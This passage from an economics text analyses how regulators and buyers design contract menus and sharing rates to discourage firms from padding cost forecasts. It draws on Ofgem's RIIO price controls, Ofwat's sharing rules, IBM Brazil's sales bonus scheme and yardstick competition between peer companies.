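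This assumes that the contractor is risk-neutral. A risk-averse contractor will pad its forecast, because a higher forecast lowers its sharing rate and so reduces its risk. In the standard model with exponential utility and normally distributed costs, a contractor that bears half of any overrun and would pay 0.5 to remove that risk pads its forecast by about 2. Making the sharing rate fall faster as the forecast rises does not reduce padding, because it raises the cost of padding and the resulting reduction in risk by the same proportion.

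A contractor's expected cost depends on its effort, which depends on the sharing rate it picks, so an honest forecast is the cost it expects at that rate. This leaves the condition on *T* unchanged but makes the penalty for padding smaller. A contractor that pads its forecast moves to a lower sharing rate, so it works less and spends more, which moves its actual cost part of the way towards the padded figure.

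### Checking the formula against Ofgem's numbers

Ofgem used a menu of this kind, called the Information Quality Incentive. Ofgem's 2018 workshop paper *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* includes the menu from RIIO-T1, the price control for gas and electricity transmission from 2013 to 2021. The figures below are part of that menu, with the baseline set at 100. The highest reward in each row of actual spending is in bold.

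| | Forecast 100 | Forecast 105 | Forecast 110 | Forecast 120 | Forecast 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing rate | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Fixed payment | 2.50 | 2.47 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Reward for spending 100 | **2.50** | 2.47 | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| Reward for spending 105 | 0.00 | **0.03** | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Reward for spending 110 | −2.50 | −2.41 | **−2.38** | −2.50 | −2.88 |
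| Reward for spending 120 | −7.50 | −7.28 | −7.13 | **−7.00** | −7.13 |
| Reward for spending 130 | −12.50 | −12.16 | −11.88 | −11.50 | **−11.38** |

A company that knows what it will spend can find its best forecast in the row for that amount, and in every row the best forecast equals the spending. A company that will spend 110 loses 2.38 with an honest forecast, but it would lose more with any other.

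The fixed payments also match the derivation. The sharing rate falls by 0.0025 for each point the forecast rises (the table shows rounded rates), so the payment should fall by 0.0025 × 10²/2, or 0.125, between forecasts of 100 and 110. It falls from 2.50 to 2.375, which Ofgem rounds to 2.38.

Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, proposed a menu that passes the same test. In the example from Oxera's *Menu regulation*, a company that will spend 95 earns 1.56 if it forecasts 95, 1.50 if it forecasts 90 and 1.31 if it forecasts 105. Ofwat's sharing rate falls twice as fast as the one in RIIO-T1, so padding the forecast by 10 costs the company 0.25 instead of 0.125.

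The fixed payment in these menus gives companies a reason to forecast truthfully. Ofwat's later cost-sharing rule, which Ofgem's workshop paper also describes, has no such payment. A company that forecasts 10 per cent below Ofwat's figure keeps 60 per cent of any underspending and bears 50 per cent of any overspending. One that forecasts 10 per cent above keeps 40 per cent and bears 60 per cent. If Ofwat's figure is 100, a company that spends 90 earns 6 with a forecast of 90 and 4 with a forecast of 110. One that spends 110 loses 5 with a forecast of 90 and 6 with a forecast of 110. A low forecast is at least as good as a high one whatever the company spends, so a company considering only these sharing rates would submit the lowest forecast even if it expected to spend more. It might not do so if it feared that the regulator would use the low forecast to cut its allowance, a concern Ofgem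 raised about the rule.

### Padding costs little, and moving the baseline pays well

If the sharing rate falls linearly with the forecast, padding the forecast by *d* costs the company ½|*s*′|*d*². Because this loss grows with the square of *d*, small exaggerations cost almost nothing. In the RIIO-T1 matrix, a company that will spend 100 loses 0.03 by padding its forecast by 5 and 0.125 by padding it by 10. In Ofgem's example from the gas distribution menu, a company that forecasts £105 million and spends £85 million receives a reward of £12.1 million. An accurate forecast would have earned it £12.4 million, so exaggerating by £20 million costs it only £0.3 million.

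The company keeps about half of the gap between the baseline and its costs, so each point added to the baseline is worth about half a point to the company. Padding the forecast by 10 points is therefore profitable if it raises the baseline by more than a quarter of a point.

Suppose a fraction λ of any padding *d* enters the baseline. The company gains roughly *s*λ*d* and loses |*s*′|*d*²/2, so it does best to pad by about λ*s*/|*s*′|. With RIIO-T1's rates, this is 200λ per cent of the baseline, or about 10 per cent if one-twentieth of the padding enters the baseline. A menu that makes truthful forecasts optimal for a fixed baseline can therefore still produce inflated forecasts if the regulator considers them when setting the baseline.

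Ofgem considered a steeper menu, in which the sharing rate would fall by one percentage point for each point added to the forecast. Padding by 10 would cost 0.5 instead of 0.125, and the gas company's exaggeration would cost £2 million. If one-twentieth of the padding got through, the best amount of padding would fall from about 10 to 2.5. But a company that honestly forecast 130 would have a sharing rate of only 20 per cent, compared with 42.5 per cent under RIIO-T1, and so much less reason to save. Ofgem also warned that relatively small differences between its own forecast and a company's could bring a severe upfront penalty, and asked the workshop whether this would change how companies forecast.

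A regulator can offset the effect of a forecast on the baseline if it knows its exact size. Under RIIO-T1, a company's allowance was 75 per cent of Ofgem's figure plus 25 per cent of its own forecast, so padding the forecast by 10 raised the allowance by 2.5. Ofgem cancelled this gain by lowering the fixed payment for a forecast of 110 from 2.38 to 1.19. The final rewards were identical to those in the table above, and in 2018 Ofgem proposed dropping the 75/25 rule because it added only complexity and confusion.

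No such correction is possible when the influence is informal, for example when a company uses its plan to persuade the regulator's engineers that a certain kind of work is expensive. Oxera lists four possible sources for a baseline: engineering models, statistical models, past spending and the companies' own first business plans. If the baseline is based on first business plans, a company can pad its plan to raise the baseline and then choose honestly from the menu. Past spending is harder to pad, but using it gives the company a reason to hold back savings before the next review. Oxera also warns that a company may inflate its forecast to get extra revenue outside the menu if the regulator uses that forecast to check whether the company can finance its work.

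The baseline therefore has to be nearly independent of the report, but the menu cannot provide such a baseline. The Soviet rule had the same weakness, because a factory gained far more by lowering its tentative target than it lost by misreporting its chosen target. Baselines taken from other companies avoid the problem if no company's forecast affects its own baseline.

### Menus with two options

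A menu with a contract for every forecast is hard to design, because the best sharing rates depend on how likely each cost is and how much effort each saving takes. A buyer could instead let suppliers choose between just two contracts, a fixed price and full reimbursement. Rogerson (2003), in *Simple Menus of Contracts in Cost-Based Procurement and Regulation*, showed that if all costs in a range are equally likely, this pair can save the buyer at least three-quarters as much as the best possible menu would, compared with reimbursing every supplier in full.

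Suppose the earlier contractor's ordinary cost for the job is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 120, and the cost of effort is unchanged. In the best menu, the sharing rate falls steadily from 100 per cent at an ordinary cost of 100 to zero at 120.

| What the client offers | Average payment | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full reimbursement only | 110.0 | 0% |
| Fixed price of 100, or full reimbursement | 107.5 | 75% |
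| One contract with a sharing rate of 50% | 107.5 | 75% |
| A sharing rate of two-thirds, or full reimbursement | 107.0 | 89% |
| The best menu | 106.7 | 100% |

Chu and Sappington (2007) found in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts* that Rogerson's pair of contracts can do badly when high costs are more likely. In one example, where the ordinary cost ranges from 100 to 200 and about 94 per cent of contractors are in the upper half of that range, the pair secures less than 19 per cent of the possible gain. A contractor either accepts the fixed price and makes every worthwhile saving, or takes reimbursement and makes none. To get any savings from the many high-cost contractors, the client has to offer a high fixed price, and so overpays the low-cost ones.

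Replacing the fixed price with a cost-sharing contract raises the figure to 80 per cent in the same case. The client can offer a moderate sharing rate that a wide range of contractors will accept, and this leaves the lowest-cost ones a smaller rent than the fixed price would. Chu and Sappington proved that this second pair always secures more than 73 per cent of the possible gain for a family of cost distributions, and their simulations with bell-shaped distributions gave the same result.

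Garrett (2014), in *Robustness of simple menus of contracts in cost-based procurement*, gives a different argument for the fixed-price pair. Garrett shows that a buyer who does not know how much suppliers dislike the effort of cutting costs can minimize its worst-case expected payment by offering them a choice between a fixed price and cost reimbursement.

With a simple menu, the buyer loses more information than money. In the example, the buyer learns only that the contractor's ordinary cost is below 110 if it takes the fixed price of 100, or above 110 if it takes reimbursement. That may be enough for a buyer that wants to keep the price down, but it is little use to one that has to plan other work around the forecast.

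Even the savings from offering a choice may be small. In the table, a single contract with a 50 per cent sharing rate does as well as Rogerson's pair, and the best menu lowers the average payment by less than a further 1 per cent. In *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies*, Brown and Sappington (2018) also found that the gains from offering a choice are typically minimal in contracts for electricity distributors that manage local energy projects.

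A menu can even leave the principal worse off. *Simple contracts* (2022) points out that, for a given level of effort, a risk-neutral agent picks the contract that pays it the most and therefore costs the principal the most. It also identifies conditions under which a single contract is best. Escobar and Pulgar (2016) reach a similar conclusion in a model where a choice of contracts gives the agent new ways to game the system, and suggest this as a reason menus are rare in practice.

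### Sales forecasts at IBM Brazil

Salespeople have a reason to forecast low when their company bases quotas on their forecasts, as in Jensen's example of the beverage company. In 1978 Gonik described a bonus scheme he had designed to prevent this, which IBM used in Brazil. *Salesforce Incentives, Market Information, and Production/Inventory Planning* (Chen 2005) gives a formula for the scheme that has the same form as the Soviet one, with sales in place of output. The salesperson earns a basic commission on each unit forecast, plus a smaller amount for each unit sold above the forecast, and loses a larger amount for each unit of shortfall. Gonik reported that the scheme worked well at IBM.

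Gonik's scheme and the Soviet rule are both menus, since each forecast selects a different payment rule, but the rules are bent lines instead of straight ones. In a paper on the Soviet scheme first circulated in 1979, Holmstrom found that letting a factory revise its target generally gives planners better results than a fixed target, provided they commit to the scheme in advance. He also connected the Soviet debate to the new theory of incentives, drawing on James Mirrlees's work on income tax and Roger Myerson's on truthful mechanisms. Caillaud and colleagues name both among the foundations of the theory of regulation that Laffont and Tirole helped to build.

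Chen then compared Gonik's bent lines with a menu of straight ones. In the model, a salesperson knows whether the market is strong or weak, and sales depend on the market, the salesperson's effort and chance. The firm must decide how much to produce before it knows what it will sell. Under either scheme, it learns the state of the market and can plan production to match. Chen calculated the best version of each scheme in 81 numerical cases. Gonik's scheme earned the firm on average 3.97 per cent more than a single straight-line contract, and the menu earned 4.27 per cent more than Gonik's scheme.

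The likely reason is that Gonik's scheme induces the same effort in both markets. Effort depends only on the basic commission, which is the same for every forecast. A menu can pay a high commission in a strong market and a low one in a weak market, which reduces the rent of a salesperson who knows the market is strong.

The difference between markets in Chen's cases favours the menu. Each case has two equally likely markets, and the same effort sells 1 or 3 more units in the strong one. In every case, Chen's formula for the best menu gives a salesperson in the weak market a flat salary and no commission. In one typical case, the commission in the strong market is 80 per cent of the firm's profit margin, while the best single contract pays 40 per cent in both markets. A smaller difference between the markets would reduce the advantage of having two rates. Chen also notes that the percentages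 depend on the firm's other operating costs, so the ranking of the schemes is more informative than the size of the gaps.

Gonik's scheme can be modified so that the commission varies with the forecast. Pay for an exact forecast would follow a curve instead of a straight line, and the rates above and below the forecast would both equal the curve's slope at that point. By choosing a forecast, the salesperson would select a contract tangent to the curve, as in Laffont and Tirole's menu. Preliminary calculations by Chen suggest that this change recovers little of the lost profit when there are only two kinds of market. In that case the firm needs only two contracts, which it could set separately, but the modified scheme offers infinitely many that must all touch the same curve. Chen expects this disadvantage to shrink as the number of possible market conditions grows.

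Gonik's scheme is also easier to run across many territories. Each new territory adds one number, its quota, while a menu needs two additional numbers for every market condition the territory might face.

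## What happened when British regulators used menus

Ofgem introduced its menu, the Information Quality Incentive, in 2004 and last used it for the electricity distribution control that ran from 2015 to 2023. Ofgem designed the menu so that each company would earn the most by forecasting what it really expected to spend. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) hears appeals against Ofgem's price controls, and its *British Gas Trading Limited v The Gas and Electricity Markets Authority* (2015) shows in detail how the menu worked in that last control.

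### A benchmark built from the companies' own plans

Ofgem compared spending plans from the 14 regional electricity networks and based its view of efficient spending on the upper quartile, a level of cost that only about a quarter of the networks would beat. It again used the 75/25 rule from the transmission menu, with a fixed payment to cancel what a network could gain by inflating its own forecast, which had a 25 per cent weight. In the CMA's figures, a company that will spend 100 gains 3.4 by forecasting 130 if there is no fixed payment. With the payment, it loses 0.6 by forecasting 130 and gains 1.7 by forecasting 100.

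Nothing offset the companies' influence on the other 75 per cent. Ten networks had to revise their plans, and their owners told the CMA that they had cut planned spending by £743 million, which led Ofgem to lower its own figure by £625 million. That is 84 pence for every pound the ten networks cut together. One network acting alone would have moved Ofgem's figure much less, but even a small effect gives a company reason to pad its plan. With this control's sharing rates, the formula in the previous section implies that if one-twentieth of a company's padding entered the baseline, it would do best to pad by about 6 per cent.

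Ofgem also offered to *fast-track* good plans, which meant accepting them early and unchanged. In electricity distribution, it fast-tracked Western Power Distribution's four networks. They received an upfront reward of 2.5 per cent of their spending and a sharing rate of 70 per cent, compared with 45 to 65 per cent for the others. Ofgem also settled their licences about eight months sooner and guaranteed that they would not end up worse off than under the later settlement.

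A fast-tracked company's allowance equals its own forecast, so the company keeps 70 pence of every pound of padding that Ofgem overlooks. The main deterrent is the risk of losing the fast-track reward. The slow-tracked companies argued that too large a reward could instead tempt a company to forecast less than it expected to spend.

### Forecasts above costs

In 2018 Ofgem compared the companies' forecasts for the RIIO-1 price controls with what they then expected to spend by the end of the period. The forecasts were too high in every sector.

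| Sector | All companies | Slow-tracked | Fast-tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas distribution | 22% | – | – |
| Electricity transmission | 20% | 23% | 14% |
| Electricity distribution | 10% | 14% | 1% |
| Gas transmission | 3% | – | – |

These percentages combine actual spending up to 2016/17 with the companies' projections for the remaining years. The electricity distribution figures are the least certain, because only two of the eight years of that price control had passed.

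Ofgem gave two possible explanations. The companies might have become more efficient or improved their service, or they might have submitted forecasts higher than they expected. The menu did little to discourage inflated forecasts. Under the electricity transmission menu, a company whose forecast is 23 points above its spending gives up only about 0.7 per cent of the baseline.

Efficiency savings are an innocent explanation only if companies did not expect them. Under the menu, companies reported what they expected to spend, so an honest forecast would already have included any planned savings. Unexpected savings should also have been largest where the sharing rate was highest. In electricity distribution, the fast-tracked networks had the highest rate but overestimated their spending by only 1 per cent, while the slow-tracked networks overestimated theirs by 14 per cent. The slow-tracked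 networks also removed £743 million from their first plans, nearly 4 per cent of the total, which suggests that those plans were somewhat inflated.

But Ofgem had fast-tracked only one electricity distribution group, which it chose because its plans looked good. It also set the slow-tracked networks' allowances £1.33 billion below their revised plans. Even if those networks had spent their full allowances, their forecasts would have been almost 8 per cent too high, which is more than half of the gap. Some may have forecast honestly and then cut or postponed work to fit a smaller budget.

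Gas distribution, where the gap was widest, had another source of underspending. The consultancy CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018) explains that the safety regulator gave gas distributors more discretion over replacing old iron pipes, but Ofgem's allowances still assumed the earlier, more expensive approach. A distributor could profit from that change without padding its forecasts. Padding probably explains part of the excess, most clearly in electricity distribution, but these figures cannot show how much.

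### Changing the terms after the plans were in

In 2013, Ofgem said that an electricity distributor would break even, earning exactly its cost of capital, if its forecast matched Ofgem's figure and it then spent that amount. In 2014, after distributors had submitted their revised plans, Ofgem raised the break-even point from 100 to 102.9 per cent of its figure.

Ofgem set a new break-even point because it had just made two further, unannounced deductions, one for input prices and one for savings from smarter grids. Together they took about £750 million off the allowances and left every slow-tracked company above Ofgem's figure, so none would have earned a reward. The new break-even point reduced the companies' upfront penalties from about £290 million to £3 million.

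British Gas Trading, an energy supplier that pays the networks' charges, appealed. It was the first network user to appeal against an Ofgem price control, according to Oxera's *Electricity distribution*. The supplier argued that the change could not improve plans companies had already submitted, and would lead them to expect smaller penalties for inflated forecasts in future. If Ofgem wanted different terms for the next control, it could announce them before the next plans were due. The menu could also work without rewarding anyone, since a slightly inflated forecast would still cost a company less than a badly inflated one.

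Ofgem agreed that the change could not affect the current plans, but argued that it would affect future ones. It had told companies that it would set its benchmark at the upper quartile of their plans, which implied that some would beat it. If it then lowered the benchmark until nobody qualified for a reward, companies would have less reason to forecast well next time. Ofgem added that customers still benefited overall, because the deductions and the new break-even point together reduced the companies' revenues by £372 million. British Gas Trading replied that customers would have benefited from the deductions anyway.

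The CMA noted that moving the break-even point changes every company's payment by the same amount, whatever it forecasts. This does not change which forecast is best. But a company that loses money from an unexpected change may not trust the regulator's next set of terms, so the effect on future honesty depends on what the regulator had led companies to expect. The CMA decided that Ofgem was entitled to soften the terms. Ofgem's deductions were large, unannounced and related to costs that were hard to forecast.

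The CMA also decided that Ofgem had softened them too much. Under an upper-quartile rule, four of the 14 networks should have been below the line where the upfront payment turns from a reward into a penalty, but six were below Ofgem's line. The CMA moved the line from 110.4 to 107.77 per cent of Ofgem's figure. This added £78 million to the penalties and reduced the companies' revenue before tax by about £105 million over eight years.

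British Gas Trading thought Ofgem had promised a formula, while Ofgem thought it had promised rewards for the best plans. Ofgem's version has a weakness as an incentive for honesty, because it rewards the least inflated plans even if every plan is inflated. But a regulator that keeps to its formula can still take away a reward that companies were counting on if it freely changes the benchmark in that formula. Ofgem dropped the menu before these networks had to submit another set of plans, so neither prediction about their future honesty was tested.

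### Three ways to replace the menu

At its 2018 workshop, Ofgem considered three options. A steeper menu would reward accuracy, Ofwat's new cost-sharing rule would reward ambition, and a blended sharing rate would reward companies for justifying their costs.

Ofwat had moved from a menu to the unequal sharing rates described in the previous section, which favour low forecasts over accurate ones. These rates penalise high forecasts more heavily than the electricity transmission menu did. If the regulator's figure is 100, a company that will spend 90 loses 2 by forecasting 110 instead of 90, compared with about 0.5 under the transmission menu. The company still has to forecast its total spending.

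By 2008, the consultancy Frontier Economics had already suggested that Ofgem tilt its menu to reward low forecasts more strongly, a suggestion that *Review of Frontier on IQI* (2008), by another consultancy, NERA, discusses. Such a tilt can offset a habit of padding, but it also gives a company that would have forecast honestly a reason to forecast too low.

Ofgem chose the blended rate for the next round of controls, RIIO-2. In the workshop's illustration, a company plans to spend 600 on work that Ofgem can check, for example against past spending or other companies' costs, and 400 on work that it cannot. The rate is 50 per cent for the first amount and zero for the second, so the company's blended rate is 30 per cent.

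Averaging the rates weakens the protection against padding. If the company adds 100 to the cost of the uncheckable work and Ofgem accepts it, the blended rate falls to about 27 per cent, but the company still keeps about 27 of the extra 100. With a separate rate of zero for that work, it would have kept nothing. A single rate does prevent a company from profiting by moving costs between categories, but Ofgem still needs the company's forecast for the work it cannot check.

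### Paying for good plans

RIIO-2 also had a business plan incentive, a reward or penalty of up to 2 per cent of a company's allowed spending. Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Sector Specific Methodology Decision* (2024) describes its four parts. Ofgem charged a penalty of 0.5 per cent for an incomplete plan and paid for proposals that went beyond ordinary business. It removed poorly justified costs from the allowance and also imposed a penalty of 10 per cent of those costs. It rewarded companies whose forecasts of the costs it could check were below its benchmark. The results ranged from a penalty of £64.1 million for National Grid's electricity transmission business to a reward of £21.8 million for Scottish Hydro Electric Transmission.

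The 10 per cent penalty was small compared with the profit from successful padding. A company with a blended rate of 33 per cent that adds 10 to a cost gains 3.3 if Ofgem accepts the addition and loses 1 if Ofgem removes it. Padding is therefore profitable unless Ofgem removes it more than about three-quarters of the time.

The reward for low forecasts had a different problem, which was that its cap made it too small. A company that forecast below the benchmark otherwise received only what it had asked for. Suppose the benchmark is 100, the company expects to spend 90 and its sharing rate is 50 per cent. If it forecasts 100, it underspends by 10 and keeps 5. If it forecasts 90, it has no underspending to share, so it needs an upfront reward of 5 to be as well off. A cap of 2 per cent limits that reward to 1.8. The company therefore does better by revealing only a small part of the saving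 it expects and keeping its share of the rest later.

Some network companies asked Ofgem to bring back the Information Quality Incentive for RIIO-3, the price controls for transmission and gas distribution that began in April 2026. Ofgem kept the business plan incentive and simplified it. Rewards and penalties are now measured as a change in shareholders' annual return, up to 0.6 percentage points in either direction. For costs that Ofgem can compare across companies, the largest reward is 0.4 points and the largest penalty 0.1. Ofgem made the penalty smaller because a company with costs above the benchmark has little power to raise its own allowance. Ofgem judges other costs on the evidence in the plan, and scores the plan's clarity and the ambition of its commitments.

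Ofgem's *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) puts the largest reward at £26.1 million over five years, for the gas distributor Cadent, and the largest penalty at £16.8 million, for SGN, another gas distributor. The allowances themselves matter much more. Ofgem approved £14.8 billion for gas distribution, and padding of 1 per cent in that figure would be worth £74 million to the companies at their sharing rate of 50 per cent.

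The rewards also depended on the regulator's own model. In the draft decision, Northern Gas Networks earned a reward of 0.373 percentage points for its comparable costs. After Ofgem received updated cost data and found an error in its model, this reward became a penalty of 0.004 points, a difference worth about £22 million to the company. A company deciding what to forecast cannot give much weight to a reward that may disappear for reasons unrelated to its forecast.

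Northern Gas Networks wanted the incentive to take more account of companies' past performance. Ofgem declined, partly because the companies had already written their plans and a new design could no longer affect their behaviour. British Gas Trading had made the same point against Ofgem ten years earlier.

### Forecasts that companies no longer have to make

RIIO-3 also relies on tools that make some forecasts unnecessary. Ofgem adjusts allowances in line with published price indices, so a company gains little by forecasting high material prices. If the amount of work is uncertain but the cost of each unit is stable, the allowance can rise and fall with the amount of work, and the company has to forecast only the unit cost. If both are uncertain, the company can use a *re-opener* to apply for money later, when it knows more about the project.

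A re-opener postpones a company's forecast, but the company can still pad it later. This matters most in electricity transmission, where Ofgem approved £10.7 billion at the start of the price control but investment over the five years could exceed £70 billion. The business plan incentive covers only the initial allowances, so Ofgem has to rely on its review of each later application to prevent padding in those forecasts.

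When a regulator relies less on companies' forecasts, its own assumptions matter more and companies have more reason to contest them. Under RIIO-3, the regulator assumes that an efficient network company can raise its productivity by 1 per cent a year. All the gas distributors appealed against this assumption in March 2026, according to the CMA's *Energy licence modification appeals 2026* (2026), and the CMA issued its decisions that October.

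The electricity distribution control that starts in April 2028 will also replace the companies' own forecasts of electricity demand. Oxera's *Ofgem's RIIO-ED3 SSMD* (2026) explains that all the networks must plan around regional scenarios from the National Energy System Operator, which published them in January 2026. The operator will also check how each company has used them. In the previous control, companies' forecasts of demand-related investment differed so much that Ofgem had to make complicated adjustments to its cost models.

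A company can therefore no longer justify a bigger budget just by predicting more electric cars and heat pumps than its neighbours. The shared scenarios may still be wrong. Heat pumps have already spread more slowly than early projections, and Ofgem has decided to fund only some demand-related work in advance. The companies' plans are due in December 2026, and Ofgem (2026) expects to make its final decisions by the end of 2027.

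The companies must still forecast the amount and cost of the work each scenario requires on their networks. Oxera reports that Ofgem has kept the reward of up to 0.4 percentage points for the cost part of the business plan incentive but removed the penalty. This partly addresses the industry's complaint that companies with low forecasts get only what they ask for. But a company that does not expect to earn the reward now loses nothing under this part of the incentive by forecasting high, so only Ofgem's benchmarks and reviews constrain it.

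Companies must also say where they could avoid building by paying customers to use less electricity at busy times. In the previous price control, a company could plan to build a new line, pay customers instead and keep a share of the difference in cost. That difference might be padding, if the company had always intended to use the cheaper method, or a real saving, if it discovered the method later. Ofgem will now fund the two methods separately, so companies will largely be unable to profit this way in either case. Ofgem has not yet decided whether a company that pays customers instead of building will count as having delivered what it promised. If not, the company could lose revenue for choosing the cheaper method.

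## Setting the baseline from peers

When a benchmark comes from the companies' own plans, as Ofgem's did, some of each company's padding enters its own baseline. In a simple average of 14 plans, one-fourteenth of its padding would. A regulator can prevent this by basing each company's baseline on what the other companies actually spent, which is called *yardstick competition*. *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (Shleifer, 1985) sets out the standard theory.

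### How the model works

Suppose a country has several identical water companies, each with a monopoly in its own town. At a price *p*, customers in each town buy *Q*(*p*) units. A company can lower its unit cost to *c* by spending *F*(*c*) on better equipment or methods, and a lower unit cost requires more spending. In Armstrong and Sappington's account of the model, the regulator knows neither function, but it can see each company's final unit cost and what the company spent to reach it.

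The regulator announces its rule first. Company *i* must charge a price equal to the average unit cost of the other companies, and it receives a transfer equal to their average spending on cost reduction. With *n* companies,

*p*ᵢ = (sum of the others' unit costs) / (*n* − 1)

*T*ᵢ = (sum of the others' spending on cost reduction) / (*n* − 1).

The companies then choose their spending, all at the same time and without coordinating. Company *i* earns

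(*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)*Q*(*p*ᵢ) + *T*ᵢ − *F*(*c*ᵢ).

Nothing the company does can change its price, its transfer or the number of units it sells. It controls only *c*ᵢ, so it earns the most by minimising its own total cost, *c*ᵢ*Q*(*p*ᵢ) + *F*(*c*ᵢ). It keeps spending until the last pound saves exactly one pound. Cutting the unit cost by a penny saves a penny on every unit sold, so this happens when

−*F*′(*c*ᵢ) = *Q*(*p*ᵢ).

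Identical companies facing the same rule end up with the same unit cost *c*, so the price is also *c*. The condition becomes −*F*′(*c*) = *Q*(*c*), which gives the same cost that a fully informed regulator would choose. The price covers the cost of each unit and the transfer covers the spending, so every company breaks even. Unlike the low-cost contractor in the menu section, no company earns an information rent, because the companies have no differences to hide.

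A company has no reason to overstate its costs in its accounts, since that would only raise the other companies' prices. But under this rule, the regulator learns each company's price only after the other companies have reported their costs, which is too late for a principal that needs the number to plan other work.

### Three companies, with and without their own costs

Suppose three companies each sell 100 units whatever the price. Each has a unit cost of £20, which it can cut by £*x* if it spends £10*x*². The efficient cut is £5, which costs £250 and saves £500.

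The table shows one company's profit when the other two have made that cut. In the third column, its price is the average unit cost of the other two, which is £15. In the last column, its price is the average of all three unit costs. The transfer is £250 in both cases.

| Cut in unit cost | Spending on the cut | Profit with own cost left out | Profit with own cost included |
|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £0 | −£250 | −£83 |
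| £3.33 | £111 | −£28 | £28 |
| £5 | £250 | £0 | £0 |
| £7 | £490 | −£40 | −£107 |

If the regulator leaves out the company's own cost when setting its price, the company does best with the efficient cut. If the regulator includes that cost, every pound the company takes off its unit cost lowers its own price by 33 pence. The company then keeps only two-thirds of what it saves, so it stops at a cut of £3.33. When all three companies do this, supplying each town costs £1,778 instead of £1,750.

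Including the company's own cost therefore has the same effect as lowering the sharing rate from 100 per cent to 1 − 1/*n*, which is 50 per cent with two companies and 93 per cent with 14. Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000) warn in *Yardstick competition* that the choice of whether to include it may have important repercussions for incentives. When one owner controls several companies, the regulator has to leave out the costs of all of them, because otherwise saving money in one would lower the price for another, and the owner would count that as a loss.

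The exception is when the regulator includes the company's own figures in both averages. The company then gives up a third of its savings but also recovers a third of its spending. These effects cancel, so it again chooses a cut of £5. This works only if the accounts record everything the company puts into saving money. They do not record managers' effort, so the company would bear all of that effort while giving up a third of the savings.

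Any figure that depends only on the other companies gives a company the same incentive to save. The regulator could use the lowest of the other companies' costs instead of the average, but if costs vary for reasons the companies cannot control, most of them would lose money. If the regulator cannot pay transfers, it can set the price at the others' average total cost, which is £17.50 in the example. Where demand responds to price, customers then buy somewhat less than they should.

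### Companies that differ

Real companies differ, but Shleifer's method can account for differences the regulator can observe. For each company, the regulator uses data from the other companies to estimate how costs vary with those differences, then sets the baseline at the cost predicted for that company.

Suppose three companies have 10, 20 and 40 per cent of their customers in the countryside, and their unit costs are £15, £16 and £18. A straight line through these points starts at £14 and rises by 10 pence for each percentage point. A fourth company with 30 per cent rural customers gets a baseline of £17. A simple average of the other three companies' costs would give it £16.33, which is 67 pence per unit too low for its share of rural customers.

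If the regulator fits a regression line to all the companies, each company's own cost affects its predicted cost. An extra pound of cost raises the company's prediction, on average, by a fraction of a pound equal to the number of coefficients divided by the number of companies. With three coefficients and 14 companies, that is about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence in a simple average. The effect is larger for a company in unusual conditions, because few others help to determine the line there. The regulator can avoid the problem by estimating a separate line for each company from the data on the others, though the estimate is then less precise.

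Differences the regulator cannot see are harder to handle. Suppose that one of the three identical companies has rocky ground, which adds £2 to its unit cost however well it works. All three make the efficient cut of £5. The company on rocky ground has a unit cost of £17 and a price of £15, so it loses £200. The other two each have a unit cost of £15 and a price of £16 (the average of £15 and £17), so they earn £100 each. To the regulator, this looks like two well-run companies and one badly run one.

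With demand fixed at 100 units, the mistake redistributes money but does not change how hard anyone works. If demand responds to price, the mistake also affects how much companies spend on reducing cost. A company with too high a price sells fewer units, so each penny off its unit cost saves less in total and it spends too little. A company with too low a price sells more units and, if it survives, spends too much.

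Adding more characteristics to the regression reduces these errors, but companies can control some of them. Suppose the regression adds £1 million a year to an electricity company's baseline for each percentage point of its network that runs underground. A company that can bury another point for £0.6 million a year gains £0.4 million a year by doing so, even if its customers see no benefit. If the company classifies the characteristic itself, such as the share of its territory that counts as difficult ground, it can raise its baseline without spending anything by exaggerating that share.

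The best characteristics for this purpose are therefore those a company cannot alter, such as rainfall or population density. Many others are partly a matter of choice. Canoy and colleagues report that regulators often struggle to correct for differences in past investment. For example, today's managers inherited old pipes that their predecessors decided not to replace. If the regulator allows for the old pipes, it rewards the company's neglect, but if it doesn't, it penalises today's managers for earlier decisions.

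### Shocks that affect everyone

Peers are also useful when the principal has a good baseline of its own. A contractor's final cost depends on its effort, on luck that affects only its own job, and on events that affect every contractor, such as a rise in the price of steel. If one contractor's cost is high and the others' costs have risen too, the most likely cause is a shared event such as the steel price rise.

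Nalebuff and Stiglitz, in *Prizes and incentives*, compare this to a school test of unknown difficulty. With many students, the average score shows how hard the test was, and the teacher can grade each student against it. Under certain assumptions about the distribution of luck, the average contains everything the other results reveal about the common shock, so the principal can judge each agent using only the average and that agent's own result. Pay based on relative results also adjusts automatically when a new machine makes everyone's work easier and raises output, so nobody has to renegotiate the piece rate.

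Suppose the part of a contractor's cost that it shares with its peers has a standard deviation of 10, and the individual part has a standard deviation of 5. The difference between the contractor's cost and a fixed baseline then has a standard deviation of about 11.2. If the baseline is instead the average cost of two peers, the standard deviation falls to 6.1, and it approaches 5 as the number of peers grows. But variation in the peers' individual costs also affects the comparison. If the shared part had a standard deviation of only 2, replacing the fixed baseline with the average of two peers would raise the contractor's risk from 5.4 to 6.1.

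The client can do better by moving the baseline only part of the way with the peers' average. With *n* contractors in all, the share of each change that minimises the contractor's risk is

*V*/(*V* + *v*/(*n* − 1)),

where *V* is the variance of the common part and *v* the variance of the individual part. This comes to 89 per cent in the first case and 24 per cent in the second. The formula assumes that a common shock adds the same amount to everyone's cost. Magill and Quinzii (2006) point out that the usual view of peers as a way to factor out common shocks rests on specific examples of this kind.

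A risk-averse contractor that bears less risk will accept a higher sharing rate and has less reason to pad its forecast. The risk-averse contractor in the menu section padded its forecast by about 2, and in that model padding is proportional to the variance of the cost. In the first case, comparing the contractor with two peers cuts the variance by 70 per cent, so the padding would fall to about 0.6.

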